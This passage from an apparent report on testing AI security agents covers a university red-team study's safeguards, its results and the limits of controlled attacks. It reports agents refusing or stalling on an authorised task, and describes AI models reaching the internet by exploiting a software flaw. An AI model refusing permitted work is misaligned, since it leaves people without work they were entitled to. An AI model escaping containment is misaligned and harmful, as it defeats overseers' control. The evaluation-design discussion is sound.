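- A written policy defined which systems the attackers could touch and banned destructive actions. The researchers also counted account lockouts, service outages and phishing as unsafe.
- A trained member of the research team watched each AI agent throughout its run.
- A member of the university's IT staff watched the network for problems at the same time.
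- The team could stop an agent in three independent ways, by ending its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection.

Lin and colleagues saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity. But only five of the AI runs produced findings, since two agents refused the task and one stalled early. After five runs without an incident, the true incident rate could still be as high as 45%. The agents also used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are much weaker than current ones.

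The results are weak evidence about the university's defenses because the IT staff knew about the test and manually approved suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked. To test a defender, an evaluator would need the study's safeguards and secrecy closer to DORA's.

The case for using AI attackers on a live network has also weakened since the study. In a statement on the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) said that OpenAI's models had reached the internet partly by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in other software. A cyber range can run without an outside connection, but a working company network needs one. Until containment improves, it's safer to let AI attackers look for weaknesses on a range and have people repeat the successful attacks on the live network.

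### What controlled attacks leave out

Testers on a live network stop before the most damaging steps. For example, they can show that they could encrypt a company's files without doing it, but then the evaluator doesn't learn whether the agent would notice the encryption and contain it before it spread. A partial solution is to copy the affected machines to a cyber range, with real passwords and customer data removed, and run the destructive part there. The testers can also encrypt dummy files on a live machine, though the agent may respond differently to a few files than to thousands.

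Testers also have less time than real attackers. The professionals in the university study had ten hours, and even DORA's 12 weeks are short compared with the year an intruder can wait. A patient attacker could provoke the agent now and then to find out which machines it never isolates and how long its isolations last. To save time, the evaluator can give the testers some of this information at the start.

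Real attackers ignore rules that testers have to obey. They can threaten employees, break into a supplier that never agreed to a test, or damage one system to distract attention from another. DORA's testers can try to deceive staff and attack suppliers within the agreed scope, but the university study banned phishing. An agent that performs well under either set of rules may therefore never have been tested against the easiest way into the network.

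Most operational technology also stays outside these tests, because even otherwise harmless network traffic can stop old industrial equipment. An evaluator can instead attack spare controllers, or real ones while the plant is shut down for maintenance. Neither test shows what the agent would do while the equipment is running, when wrongly isolating a device could injure someone.
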